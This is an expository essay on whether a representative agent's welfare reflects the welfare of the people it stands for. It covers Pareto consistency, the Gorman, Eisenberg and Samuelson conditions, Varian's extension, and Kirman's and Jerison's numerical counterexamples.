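# Can maximising a representative agent's welfare improve every individual's welfare? Jerison's counterexample and the aggregation of preferences

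## What a representative agent is, and how it could misrepresent people

A representative agent is an imaginary person whose choices stand in for the combined choices of a group, such as a household or all the consumers in a country. Economists specify what this person wants and can afford, work out what the person would buy, and treat the answer as the group's total purchases. Many also count a tax reform as a gain for the group if it makes the representative agent better off.

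A group need not gain when its representative agent does, even though the agent buys exactly what the group buys. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, recounts that the economist Michael Jerison produced the first numerical example in 1984 of an agent that prefers one situation to another although every person it represents prefers the reverse. A household of two people is enough to introduce the terms needed to explain how this is possible.

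### A household of two people

Ann and Ben split 100 a week equally and spend it on food and fuel, which each cost 1 per unit. Ann's budget is every combination of food and fuel that her 50 can pay for. A utility function assigns higher numbers to combinations a person likes better. Suppose Ann's utility is food^0.8 × fuel^0.2 and Ben's is food^0.4 × fuel^0.6. Ann does best by spending 80% of her money on food, so she buys 40 units of food and 10 of fuel. Ben does best by spending 40% of his on food, so he buys 20 units of food and 30 of fuel. Their demands are the quantities they buy as functions of income and prices.

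Neither of them changes these percentages when income changes, so with ten times the money, Ann would buy ten times as much of both goods. Economists call such preferences homothetic, meaning that at given prices, a person divides their budget in the same way at every income. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is not very realistic, since poorer households usually spend a larger share of their money on food than richer ones do.

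A situation is a total income together with a set of prices. We compare situations from Ann's point of view using her indirect utility, which is the highest utility she can reach with a given income at given prices. With 50 to spend and both prices at 1, it is about 30.3. A distribution rule fixes how much of the total income each person receives in each situation. Here the rule is an equal split, so Ann receives 50 when the total is 100. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, points out that such a rule need not come from who owns what and can include the effects of taxes and transfers.

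Together, Ann and Ben buy 60 units of food and 40 of fuel. An imaginary person with an income of 100 and the utility function food^0.6 × fuel^0.4 would buy the same basket. As long as Ann and Ben keep splitting their total income equally, that person would match their combined purchases at any total income and any prices. The imaginary person is therefore a representative agent in the full sense, which requires more than a match in the one observed situation.

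Now suppose the price of fuel doubles, with some extra income to help offset the increase. The table gives the indirect utilities, with the price of food fixed at 1.

| Situation | Ann | Ben | Representative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income 100, fuel at 1 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 51.0 |
| Total income 120, fuel at 2 | 31.7 | 20.2 | 46.4 |
| Total income 160, fuel at 2 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 61.9 |

Utilities can be compared only within a column, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary scale. When total income rises to 120, Ann is slightly better off because she buys little fuel, but Ben is much worse off and the agent is worse off too. At 160, all three are better off than at the start.

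In this household, the agent agrees with Ben about the middle row because it ranks situations exactly as a planner maximising the product of Ann's and Ben's utilities would. The square of the agent's figure in any row is about 3.37 times that product. As long as utilities are positive, their product is a social welfare function, which turns everyone's utilities into one number and rises when all of them rise. Their sum is another. The agent can therefore never oppose Ann and Ben when the two of them agree.

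The example depends on the equal split. If Ben gives 10 of his money to Ann, the household buys 4 more units of food and 4 fewer of fuel, although total income and prices have not changed. No single agent who faces only total income and prices could match both baskets. Jerison explains that, without a fixed distribution rule, a representative agent exists only if everyone would spend an extra unit of money in the same way, at every income level. He calls such groups extremely implausible. Fixing the rule relaxes this requirement but excludes pure redistributions of money from the analysis. Even then, he notes, a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative agent.

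### Predicting choices and judging welfare

An economist can use a representative agent for two different purposes. One is to predict choices, such as how much fuel the household will buy if the price doubles. The agent predicts perfectly if its choices equal the household's total choices. The other is to judge welfare, such as whether the people in the household will be better off.

Economists have separate names for agents fit for each job. *Aggregate Demand*, a set of University of Tokyo lecture notes (Oyama, 2025), gives the textbook definitions. Given a distribution rule, a "positive" representative consumer exists if some complete and transitive ranking of baskets would generate the group's total demand. That consumer is also "normative", relative to a particular social welfare function, if the distribution rule divides total income to maximise that function in every situation. Ann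 and Ben's agent is normative relative to the product of their utilities, because an equal split maximises that product. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) draw the same distinction and add that only the normative kind has a meaningful role in welfare economics.

The positive definition concerns only totals. An economist constructs the agent by adding up everyone's purchases and looking for a utility function that would have produced the sums. Ann's and Ben's own rankings affect the result only through what each of them buys, and the economist never compares the agent's ranking with theirs. This would hardly matter if there were only one person. If Ann buys one basket when she could have afforded another, her choice is decent evidence that she prefers it, and she is also the one who will consume it. But no one person consumes the household's 60 units of food and 40 of fuel. Whether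 a change is good for Ann depends on how much of the total she gets and on what she wants, and the same total is consistent with many ways of dividing the goods and many different preferences.

For instance, if we replace Ann and Ben with two people who each have the utility function food^0.6 × fuel^0.4, the household's purchases and its representative agent stay the same. Because their preferences are identical and homothetic, the way they split the money no longer affects the household's total purchases. If we then move 40 of one person's 50 to the other, the agent still predicts those purchases correctly and its utility stays at 51.0, even though one person has lost four-fifths of her income.

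Economists often use representative agents to make judgments that data on total purchases could not directly confirm. Jerison discusses an example from the macroeconomist Robert Lucas, who in 1987 used an agent fitted to features of total demand in the United States. This agent would accept a 42% cut in initial consumption if its consumption then grew at 6% a year instead of 3%. Later data could help test the model's forecasts of spending, but using the model to measure what faster growth is worth to Americans also requires assuming that the agent's preferences are related to theirs.

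Jerison assumes that the representative agent predicts total choices perfectly, at all incomes and prices, because this is the most favourable case for using one. Any faults in its welfare judgments in that case are not forecasting errors. Real models seldom match total choices perfectly, so one could object that the gap between predicting choices and judging welfare is not yet worth worrying about. Jerison replies that imperfect matching can only amplify the disagreements about welfare.

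### Pareto consistency

What should one ask of an agent before trusting it with the second job? Asking it to agree with everybody is too much, since people disagree with each other. A much weaker requirement is that it go along with them when they are unanimous. Let A and B be two situations. Write v_i(A) for the indirect utility of person i in situation A, given the income that the distribution rule assigns to that person there, and V(A) for the representative agent's indirect utility. The agent is Pareto consistent if, for every pair of situations A and B,

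**if v_i(A) > v_i(B) for every person i, then V(A) > V(B).**

A representative agent is Pareto inconsistent if it prefers A to B although everyone in the group prefers B to A. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose standard for an improvement likewise avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Strictly, the agent is also inconsistent if it is indifferent between A and B while everyone prefers the same one, but this case differs little from the first. If everyone prefers A and the agent is indifferent, a small enough rise in total income in B will make the agent prefer B while everyone in the group still prefers A.

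The condition is weak enough that an agent could satisfy it while giving Ben's interests almost no weight. It applies to the table's bottom row only because both Ann and Ben are better off there than at the start, and it doesn't restrict how the agent ranks the middle row, where Ann gains and Ben loses.

That is why breaking it is a more serious fault than ignoring inequality. Economists who use representative agents generally admit that they are leaving distribution out. Kirman quotes the usual caveat, "we will ignore distributional considerations", and Jerison says the method is attractive because it lets analysts concentrate on efficiency and set equity aside. Someone can object to setting equity aside and still accept the conclusion about efficiency. For example, a person who thinks a reform is unfair to Ben may agree that it makes the total larger, and propose to compensate him.

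A Pareto inconsistent agent prefers A to B even though every person prefers B. Choosing A therefore creates no winners who could compensate the losers. This is a failure of efficiency, the one thing the representative agent was meant to get right, and giving more or less weight to the poor does not fix it. A planner who adds up utilities will choose B, and so will one who looks only at the worst-off person, because both the sum and the minimum rise when everyone's utility rises. A strict egalitarian might accept a loss for everyone in exchange for more equality, but that view falls outside the definition of a social welfare function, and an agent fitted to total purchases has no measure of equality anyway.

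In *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, Dow and Werlang (1986) showed that the agent's utility can rise when every actual consumer is worse off. They also proved that when this cannot happen, some social welfare function agrees with the agent's preferences, and they constructed it. Pareto consistency therefore allows the agent's utility to be read as a measure of the group's welfare. That measure may not be an attractive one, and Jerison notes that a planner could reasonably prefer another.

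Oyama's normative condition guarantees Pareto consistency, but Jerison found that an agent can be Pareto consistent without meeting it. Matching total demand guarantees neither the condition nor Pareto consistency. In *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, Jerison (2023) makes the general point that a representative agent may exist even when the income distribution is not optimal for any social welfare function, and that this agent may be Pareto inconsistent.

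### Where the device came from

The idea of a representative agent predates the models that made it important. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth wrote of a "representative particular", a single dealer who stands for a class of competitors. Kirman observes that Edgeworth at least had two such dealers, who traded with each other, whereas modern macroeconomic models commonly have one.

Alfred Marshall's version was a firm, which he used to describe the costs behind an industry's supply when some businesses are struggling to start and others have grown unusually large. In *Principles of Economics*, he wrote that the representative firm is "in a sense an average firm", with a fairly long life, fair success and normal ability in its management. Historians usually date the idea to 1890, when the book first appeared. But Robbins (1997), in *The Representative Firm*, an essay first published in 1928, could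 not find it in the first edition, and Schohl (1999), in *The Paradoxical Fate of the Representative Firm*, dates it to 1891. Marshall made limited use of the representative firm, and nothing in his account makes it a measure of anyone's welfare. Even so, according to Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, critics attacked it for ignoring important differences between firms and drove it out of economics.

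The representative agent came back in the 1970s for another purpose. Macroeconomists had been estimating relationships between totals, such as national income and national consumption, and using them to forecast the effects of policy. In 1976 Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so the old relationships may not hold under the new policy. Economists responded by deriving the totals from the decisions of people who maximise utility, an approach known as microfoundations. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) reports that using a representative agent then became standard practice. The paper uses the term more strictly, requiring the agent to have the same type of preferences as the people it represents. Economists have applied representative agents to business cycles, saving and the design of taxes.

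Kirman thinks macroeconomists adopted the representative agent for convenience. To compare an economy before and after a policy, they want a model with one equilibrium (one set of prices at which supply meets demand) that the economy returns to when disturbed. A model with a single textbook consumer has such an equilibrium, but a model with many may not. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the standard assumptions about individuals put almost no restrictions on the group's total demand. Macroeconomists avoid this problem by simply assuming that the whole economy behaves like one person.

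None of these motives has much to do with measuring welfare. Economists introduced the agent to get predictions out of a model, and because it came with a utility function, they could also use it to measure welfare without extra work. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, remark that macroeconomic models typically assume a representative agent with little discussion of what the assumption requires or implies. Hartley, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Representative Agent*, says that nobody has ever written an explicit defence of the technique.

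## The case for judging welfare by one representative agent

Hartley may be right that nobody has written a full defence of the representative agent, but economists have proved several results that a defender could use. Each gives a condition under which the agent's utility is also a social welfare function, so that a rise in it counts as a gain for the group by at least one defensible standard. In *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, Varian (1981) tried to make the best possible case for drawing welfare conclusions from total purchases. He had no doubt that data on individuals are better, but economists often have only totals, and then they must either use them or make no welfare judgement.

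The easiest case is a group whose members have the same preferences and income. Whatever raises the representative agent's utility then raises everyone's. Varian concedes that no country is exactly like this, but thinks the assumption may be roughly true if a large middle class makes most of the purchases and the goods are broad categories such as "food" or "housing". The more useful results allow people to differ.

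### Gorman's condition: everyone spends extra money in the same way

Write p for the list of prices, y_i for person i's income and y for the total. In 1953 W. M. Gorman described groups for which the division of income makes no difference to total purchases, a problem that G. B. Antonelli had studied in 1886. Everyone in such a group has an indirect utility of the form

**v_i(y_i, p) = a_i(p) + b(p) y_i.**

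The term a_i(p) can differ from person to person, but b(p), the utility of one more unit of money, must be the same for everyone, rich or poor.

A rule called Roy's identity leads from these utilities to purchases. The quantity of a good that a person buys equals the harm from a small rise in its price divided by the benefit of a small rise in income. (If Ann buys 10 units of fuel and the price goes up by a penny, she loses about as much as if someone had taken 10 pence from her.) Person i therefore buys this much of good k:

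**x_ik = −[∂a_i/∂p_k + y_i ∂b/∂p_k] / b.**

Adding up over everyone gives

**X_k = −[Σ ∂a_i/∂p_k + y ∂b/∂p_k] / b.**

Aggregate demand therefore depends on individual incomes only through their total. Roy's identity gives the same quantities for a single person whose indirect utility is V(y, p) = Σa_i(p) + b(p)y, so that person is a representative agent, whatever the distribution rule.

Suppose Ann and Ben have different preferences from before. Ann first buys the 20 units of food she cannot do without, and Ben first buys 10 units of fuel. Each then spends 60% of any remaining money on food and 40% on fuel. Food and fuel each cost 1 per unit.

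| Division of 100 | Ann buys | Ben buys | Household buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 38 food, 12 fuel | 24 food, 26 fuel | 62 food, 38 fuel |
| Ann 60, Ben 40 | 44 food, 16 fuel | 18 food, 22 fuel | 62 food, 38 fuel |

Giving Ann 10 of Ben's money changes what each of them buys but not the total amount of each good they buy together. Their representative agent first buys 20 units of food and 10 of fuel, then spends the remaining 70 on the two goods in the same 60:40 proportion.

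V is also the sum of everyone's utilities, since Σv_i = Σa_i + bΣy_i. If everyone is better off, the sum is higher, so the agent is Pareto consistent. For someone studying efficiency on its own, it matters more that when a reform changes prices and total income and V rises, the winners could compensate the losers and have money left over. To be as well off as before at the new prices, person i needs an income of (old v_i − new a_i) / new b. These incomes add up to (old V − Σ new a_i) / new b, which is less than the new total income exactly when the new V is above the old one. The transfers would not change total demand, so they would not change prices either. An economist could then report that the reform is efficient without judging who should gain from it.

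This is a good argument, but very few groups meet the condition. Differentiating x_ik with respect to y_i gives −(∂b/∂p_k)/b, which depends on neither the person nor the person's income. If a pensioner would spend 12 pence of the next pound on bread, so would a billionaire. Lozada (2023), in *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics*, expresses this with Engel curves, which plot how much of a good a household buys at each income. Gorman's condition requires the Engel curves for each good to be straight lines with the same slope for all households. Following a textbook by Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer, Lozada reports a consensus that this is quite unrealistic. It excludes any good that people start buying only when they can afford it.

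The condition becomes stricter if it must hold at every income down to zero. Because nobody can buy a negative quantity, someone with no money buys nothing, so the a_i terms must disappear. Everyone then has identical homothetic preferences, which contradicts Engel's law, the finding that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. For example, the formula for Ann's purchases fails if her income falls below the 20 she needs for food.

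A defender could reply that most curves look straight over a short enough stretch. That is fair for a group of people with similar incomes, but less convincing for a whole country or for narrowly defined goods. Lozada is concerned with merger cases, where the goods may be rival brands of dry cat food and many households buy none of a given brand even at high incomes.

### Eisenberg's condition: fixed income shares and homothetic preferences

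Ann and Ben in the original household do not satisfy Gorman's condition, because Ann spends 80% of any extra money on food and Ben spends 40%. They still have a Pareto consistent agent, which follows from a result Edmund Eisenberg published in 1961. The result applies even when people's preferences differ, as long as all the preferences are homothetic and each person i receives a fixed share θ_i of total income.

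Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, restate the result. Measure each person's utility so that doubling the quantity of every good doubles it. For any total basket x, define

**U(x) = the largest value of u_1(x_1)^θ_1 × … × u_m(x_m)^θ_m over all ways of dividing x among the m people.**

The basket the group buys has the highest U of all the baskets it could afford. An agent with utility function U would therefore buy the same basket.

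The reason is that a planner who wanted to maximise this product would choose the shares that people already have. With homothetic preferences, person i's indirect utility is y_i / e_i(p), where e_i(p) is what one unit of utility costs that person. The logarithm of the product is then

**Σθ_i ln y_i − Σθ_i ln e_i(p).**

Prices appear only in the second sum, which does not depend on how the money is divided, so the planner's best division is the same at all prices. At that division, moving a penny from one person to another makes no difference, so θ_i / y_i is equal for everyone and person i gets θ_i y.

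However the planner divides any other basket the group could afford, each person could do at least as well by freely spending what their part costs. So the product cannot be higher than it would be if everyone received those amounts as income. People already have the division of income that makes the product highest, so no affordable basket can give a higher product than the actual one.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev have a shorter proof. A person with homothetic preferences buys quantities equal to income times the slopes of ln e_i(p) with respect to each price. If each person's income is θ_i y, their total purchases equal total income y times the slopes of Σθ_i ln e_i(p). The agent's cost of a unit of utility is therefore a geometric mean of everyone's costs, weighted by income share. Ann's cost rises with the fuel price to the power 0.2 and Ben's with the fuel price to the power 0.6, so with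 equal shares their agent's cost rises with the fuel price to the power 0.4. This matches the agent who spent 40% of the household's income on fuel, and explains why that agent ranked situations by the product of Ann's and Ben's utilities.

The product is a social welfare function, but its weights come from the income distribution. If one landlord always receives 90% of a village's income, his utility is raised to the power 0.9 in the product, and a planner using those exponents would consider his 90% share ideal. Any fixed division of income, however unequal, is ideal under some weighted product. Jerison similarly notes that representative agents' preferences in general give more weight to richer people, who consume more.

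Even with homothetic preferences and fixed shares, another common measure of welfare can disagree with the agent. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, the agent has 3 to spend and devotes a third of it to good 1 and the rest to good 2. New tariffs raise the price of good 1 from 1 to 32, while the price of good 2 falls from 64 to 32. The agent's utility halves, which is as bad as losing 1.5 at the old prices. If everyone in the group has the agent's preferences, their losses also add up to 1.5. But the same total demand could come from one person who has 2 to spend and wants only good 2, and another who has 1 and wants only good 1. For the winner, the change is worth 2 at the old prices, and for the loser it is as bad as losing 31/32. The net gain is 33/32. (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev print 63/32, which looks like a slip in arithmetic and does not affect the sign.)

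The example is a weaker objection to using a representative agent than it seems. At the new prices, the loser would need another 31 to be as well off as before, and the winner could spare only 1. Many people would therefore judge the reform to be bad, as the agent's welfare implies. Still, total demand alone is not enough to tell whether the gains and losses, measured at the old prices, sum to a net gain. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that, when preferences are homothetic, the gain calculated for the agent is the lowest total gain consistent with total demand, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. They suggest that this may help explain why recent trade models find surprisingly small gains from trade.

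Eisenberg's condition also conflicts with Engel's law, because it requires homothetic preferences. If everyone had such preferences and income shares were fixed, total demand would also be homothetic, but Varian says that economists who test for this typically reject it. Macroeconomists usually give their agents homothetic preferences anyway, as Lucas did in his growth calculation.

The fixed shares matter just as much. Suppose Ann lives off an oil well and Ben off a farm. When the price of fuel doubles, Ann's share of total income rises, and Eisenberg's proof no longer applies. Varian cites a 1976 result by Mantel that people who have homothetic preferences and own the various goods in almost the same proportions can generate practically any pattern of total demand, net of what they own. A slight departure from fixed shares can therefore leave a group with no representative agent. *Monodromy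 of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) constructs an economy whose consumers have different homothetic preferences and live off what they own, and notes that it does not reduce to a representative consumer.

### Samuelson's condition: someone always divides income optimally

In 1956 Paul Samuelson put the restriction entirely on the division of income. People can have any ordinary preferences, provided that somebody divides the total to maximise the same social welfare function W at all prices and total incomes. In a family, this might be a parent. In a country, it would have to be the government. The representative agent's indirect utility is then

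**V(y, p) = the largest W(v_1(y_1, p), …, v_m(y_m, p)) over all divisions of y.**

Jerison credits the result to Samuelson and to Moore and Chipman's *On social welfare functions and the aggregation of preferences* (1979). The argument for Eisenberg's product also works for W. No division of another affordable basket gives a higher W than the actual purchases do, so the agent is content to buy the group's basket. The agent might be equally content with some other basket, but Jerison shows that such ties don't arise if total demand varies smoothly with income and prices.

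Pareto consistency holds because the rule divides income optimally in both A and B, so V(A) = W(v_1(A), …, v_m(A)) and V(B) = W(v_1(B), …, v_m(B)). If everyone is better off in A than in B, W is higher in A, so V(A) > V(B).

Gorman's and Eisenberg's groups both satisfy Samuelson's condition. In Gorman's, money adds the same utility whoever receives it, so every division maximises the sum of utilities. In Eisenberg's, the fixed shares maximise the weighted product of utilities. Samuelson also allowed for a planner who changes the shares when prices change. For example, a planner might always want the original Ann and Ben to have equal utilities, using the numbers from the earlier table. With 100 to divide and fuel at 1, this planner gives Ann 45.7 and Ben 54.3. If fuel doubles in price and total income stays the same, Ann's share has to fall to 38.9 and Ben's has to rise to 61.1.

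Defenders' best answer to the complaint that representative agents ignore distribution is Samuelson's condition, which lets an analyst set equity aside because someone else is already dealing with it. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) uses a version of this argument for a model of what shoppers buy together. Up to a rescaling, its representative consumer's utility is proportional to the highest welfare a utilitarian planner could reach through transfers, given the total quantities. The paper recommends the framework for comparing policies that work mainly through total consumption. But people reach that level of welfare only if someone makes the transfers.

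The condition is more plausible for a family that pools its money than for a country. A planner would have to know how each person's utility depends on prices and respond to every change in relative prices, as in the fuel example. Jerison also proved that a typical distribution rule is not optimal for any social welfare function, so a society that divides income by habit, law and ownership is unlikely to have an optimal one.

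### Varian's extension to taxes, rationing and other policies

Varian thought it fairly plausible that governments roughly maximise some fixed welfare function, since they redistribute with some consistency when relative prices change. He found it harder to believe that they do so with lump-sum transfers, payments that do not depend on anything the recipient does. Governments mostly use taxes, subsidies, rationing and quotas, so he asked whether Samuelson's result also holds for these policies.

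Varian separates policies that only redistribute goods from policies that change what the economy can produce, such as research subsidies. For any total basket of goods X, let U(X) be the highest welfare the government can reach with its redistributive policies. Imperfect policies make U(X) lower than perfect transfers would, but U(X) still depends only on the total basket. The government then chooses the basket with the highest U among those the economy can produce.

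Suppose that U is smooth and concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the average of their utilities. At the chosen basket X_t, the slopes of U are proportional to the prices P_t that producers face, since otherwise the government could raise U by having the economy produce a little more of one good and less of another. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so for any other basket X_s

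**U(X_s) ≤ U(X_t) + λ_t P_t · (X_s − X_t),**

where λ_t is a positive number. If X_s would have cost no more than X_t at those prices, the last term is zero or negative, and U(X_t) is at least as high as U(X_s). Economists call X_t revealed preferred to X_s, because the group chose it when X_s was affordable. Every such comparison leads to a basket with an equal or lower U. A chain of them can therefore never lead back to a basket that was strictly cheaper than the one chosen at the last step. By a theorem of Sydney Afriat, purchases without loops of this kind could all have come from one utility maximiser.

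U will be concave if W is concave and the government's policies are flexible enough that, for any mixture of two allocations they can bring about, some policy does at least as well with the same total quantities. Lump-sum transfers meet this condition. Varian thinks many other sets of policies would too, although he does not work through a particular tax system. He also illustrates how, if U is not concave, a government can maximise it and still choose two baskets that are each revealed preferred to the other, so no single maximiser could have made both choices.

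The proof of this result uses the prices that producers face. If the government taxes goods, shoppers pay different prices, and the result does not cover an agent fitted to those prices.

If Varian's assumptions and some regularity conditions hold, and the economist knows the entire demand function, the fitted utility function must rank baskets exactly as U does. It can then guide policy under two further assumptions, which Varian calls "somewhat heroic": the government still accepts the welfare function it was maximising when the data were collected, and it actually carries out the redistribution assumed in U.

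### Whether total purchases look like one person's choices

To the charge that these conditions are unrealistic, defenders can also reply that total purchases seldom contradict the idea of a single maximiser, whatever the reason. Jerison reports that national data on purchases over time rarely contain loops of revealed preference, citing a 1981 paper by Steven Landsburg on the United Kingdom and a 1982 paper by Varian.

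This evidence is old, and the test is easy to pass in a growing economy. If people can afford the basket of any earlier year but could never have afforded the basket of a later one, later baskets are revealed preferred to earlier ones and never the reverse. There can then be no loop, whatever people buy. The test can detect inconsistent choices only when prices change a lot compared with incomes.

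In *Optimal Income Distribution Rules and Representative Consumers*, Jerison (1994) found a more demanding test for groups with fixed income shares. If the shares are optimal for some social welfare function, people's purchases must spread further apart when all their incomes rise by the same amount. Roughly, those who already spend an unusually large share of their income on a good must also tend to spend more of any extra income on it. Jerison later reported that household data from France, the United Kingdom and the United States fit this pattern, and that the French data did so even with spending split into 60 categories. This is better evidence than the absence of loops, because it comes from households. But while optimal shares imply this pattern, finding it does not prove that the shares are optimal. In 1997 Jerison still left open whether a group that has both this pattern and a representative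 agent must have a Pareto consistent representative agent.

A more basic reason not to be impressed by a good fit is that an analyst who is free to assume any convenient division of income can nearly always find a representative agent. Chambers and Echenique (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, consider a finite set of observations of what each person bought, with everyone facing the same prices. They assume that at least one person bought less than the group's total in every observation. If each person's purchases could have come from a utility maximiser, and so could the totals, then there are utility functions for everyone, and one for a representative agent, that fit all the data. With these functions, for every set of prices and every total income, some division of the money makes the group buy what the agent would choose. Chambers and Echenique offer this as a caveat about Samuelson's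 approach, and they point out that the division need not maximise any social welfare function.

Gorman's, Eisenberg's and Samuelson's conditions each guarantee a Pareto consistent agent, but Jerison showed that a group can have a representative agent without meeting any of them. To show that one of the conditions holds, an economist would need individual data on how income is divided and how people at different incomes spend it. Economists use totals because they often lack such data.

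## Kirman's case against, and his two-person illustration

Economists who use a representative agent in applied work seldom check whether Gorman's, Eisenberg's or Samuelson's condition holds. Alan Kirman thought the practice was indefensible. In a 1992 article, he wrote that such models lead to conclusions which are "usually misleading and often wrong", and that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial".

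Kirman had four objections to the representative agent. There is no plausible formal reason to assume that a group of people who each maximise their own utility behaves like one maximiser. Even if the group does, the representative agent may react to a new policy differently from the people it stands for. Even if it reacts exactly as they do, it may prefer the first of two situations when every one of them prefers the second. And when a model with a representative agent fails an empirical test, economists cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one person could stand for everybody.

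Varian had hoped that a large middle class might make a country roughly like a group of identical people. Kirman had already found, in a 1986 paper with K. Koch, that being roughly identical is not enough for total demand to behave well. For any pattern of total demand, net of what people own, that meets a few basic requirements such as respecting the group's budget, there is a group of people with identical preferences and almost equal incomes that generates it, however badly behaved the pattern is. Even for a group this similar, a single person with its shared preferences and total income will generally not buy what the group buys.

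### From predicting reactions to judging welfare

The objection about welfare builds on the one about policy changes. Policies often affect people differently, and many are meant to. A representative agent constructed from a group's choices under the old policy may therefore not match the group under the new one. Kirman mentions two papers that make this point. John Geweke constructed an example in which a representative-agent model gives the wrong effects for production subsidies. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The requirements changed the behaviour of only some investors. A representative agent could still match the whole market afterwards, but it was a different agent from the one that matched it before.

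Macroeconomists can always write down preferences for an imaginary person who would choose the group's total purchases at current prices. Kirman finds this person less representative, because "only his equilibrium, and not his choices in general, coincide with society's". If prices change, there is no reason to expect his choices to keep matching the group's.

Kirman then sets these difficulties aside and supposes that the agent's choice equals the group's total both before and after the change, which he calls a "pious hope". Even then, he argues, everyone in the group may prefer the outcome that the agent ranks lower, so judging the change by the agent's preference is fatally flawed. He says it is easy to find macroeconomists who treat a gain for the agent as a gain for society. He names none of them, to avoid "the wrath of my colleagues", but Lucas's growth calculation is an example.

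Kirman gives the intuition with a diagram of two goods and two people. Each person has indifference curves, which join baskets that the person likes equally, and baskets on higher curves are better. Both people face the same budget line, and each chooses the point where it touches their highest reachable curve. Prices then change, and both choose again on a new budget line. Their purchases add up to one total before the change and another after it, each on a budget line for the pair. Kirman then draws indifference curves for the representative agent that touch the pair's budget lines at these two totals, so the agent makes the same choices as the pair. But the agent prefers the total from one situation, while both people prefer their own baskets from the other.

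### The same idea in numbers

Kirman's diagram has no numbers. The following example, constructed for the purpose, supplies some.

Ann and Ben now have new preferences and fixed incomes. Ann has an income of 12 and the utility function x^(2/3) y^(1/3), where x is units of food and y is units of fuel, so she spends two-thirds of her income on food. Ben has an income of 16 and the utility function x^(3/4) y^(1/4), so he spends three-quarters of his income on food. In the cheap-food situation, food costs 1 and fuel costs 4. In the cheap-fuel situation, food costs 4 and fuel costs 1.

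| | Cheap food | Cheap fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 8 food, 1 fuel | 2 food, 4 fuel |
| Ann's utility | 4.00 | 2.52 |
| Ben buys | 12 food, 1 fuel | 3 food, 4 fuel |
| Ben's utility | 6.45 | 3.22 |
| Household buys | 20 food, 2 fuel | 5 food, 8 fuel |

Ann spends 8 on food and 4 on fuel in both situations. This buys her 8 units of food and 1 of fuel when food costs 1, and 2 units of food and 4 of fuel when food costs 4. Ben spends 12 on food and 4 on fuel. Both spend most of their money on food, so both prefer food to be cheap.

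Now consider an imaginary person with the household's income of 28 and the utility function

**U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 4y − 28 and 4x + y − 23.**

When food is cheap, a basket costs x + 4y. This person can spend at most 28, so x + 4y − 28 is at most zero for any basket they can afford, and U is therefore at most zero too. For the household's 20 units of food and 2 of fuel, the two expressions are 0 and 59. U is the smaller of these, 0, so no affordable basket is better.

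When fuel is cheap, a basket costs 4x + y. An affordable basket again costs at most 28, so 4x + y − 23 is at most 5. For the household's basket of 5 units of food and 8 of fuel, the two expressions equal 9 and 5. The smaller is 5, so this is also the best basket the person can afford.

The imaginary person is therefore willing to buy exactly what the household buys in both situations. But U is 0 when food is cheap and 5 when fuel is cheap, so this person prefers cheap fuel, while Ann and Ben both prefer cheap food.

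The agent disagrees with them because it prefers to have similar amounts of food and fuel. If it has much more food than fuel, it will give up four units of food for one of fuel, and if it has much more fuel than food, it will give up four units of fuel for one of food. The household's basket of 20 and 2 is very lopsided, while the basket of 5 and 8 is not.

The agent is willing to buy the household's baskets, but it doesn't strictly prefer them to every other basket it can afford. When food is cheap, for example, it would be just as happy with 12 units of food and 4 of fuel. We can break these ties by slightly changing the utility function, subtracting 0.01 × [(x − 20)² + (y − 2)²] from the first expression and 0.01 × [(x − 5)² + (y − 8)²] from the second. The agent's utility is still 0 and 5 at the household's two baskets, and every other affordable basket is now strictly worse. The agent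 still wants more of both goods throughout the range it can afford.

### Jerison's objection

In a footnote to his 1997 paper, Jerison grants that the agent in Kirman's figure has very different preferences from the two people, but objects that the agent's choices match their total purchases only in the two situations being compared. Jerison's definition of a representative agent requires a match in every situation, so this agent does not qualify.

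Suppose food still costs 1 but the price of fuel falls from 4 to 3.90. Ann and Ben go on buying 20 units of food, and their fuel purchases rise from 2 units to about 2.05. The agent with the utility function U would cut its food from 20 units to about 4.4 and buy about 6.1 units of fuel. With the ties removed, the jump would be smaller, but the agent would still buy too little food. An economist who used this agent to predict the effect of a small fuel subsidy would be badly wrong.

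An agent that does match the household everywhere is easy to find. Ann and Ben spend 8 + 12 = 20 of their 28 on food whatever the prices are, so the agent must spend five-sevenths of its income on food. Its utility function is

**x^(5/7) y^(2/7).**

This agent's utility is 10.36 when food is cheap and 5.72 when fuel is cheap, so it prefers cheap food, as Ann and Ben do. Their agreement is guaranteed as long as Ann and Ben keep the same shares of total income, because they then meet Eisenberg's condition. Moving from cheap fuel to cheap food multiplies Ann's utility by 1.59, Ben's by 2 and the agent's by 1.81. The disagreement in the example came from choosing a bad substitute for the household's actual representative agent, so it is not evidence against that agent.

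Kirman criticises macroeconomists for using an imaginary person whose choices in general do not coincide with society's, but the same is true of the person in his own figure, who matches society in two situations instead of one. He could fairly reply that he only asked for a match before and after the change, which his agent provides. He could also fairly say that economists never observe a group at every income and every set of prices, so in practice they always work with agents fitted to a limited number of observations.

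### Why two observations leave the ranking open

An economist who sees only the household's two total baskets has no evidence about which one a single maximiser would prefer. When food was cheap, the basket of 5 units of food and 8 of fuel would have cost 37, and the household had 28. When fuel was cheap, the basket of 20 units of food and 2 of fuel would have cost 82. Each time, the household couldn't afford the basket it didn't buy, so neither basket is revealed preferred to the other.

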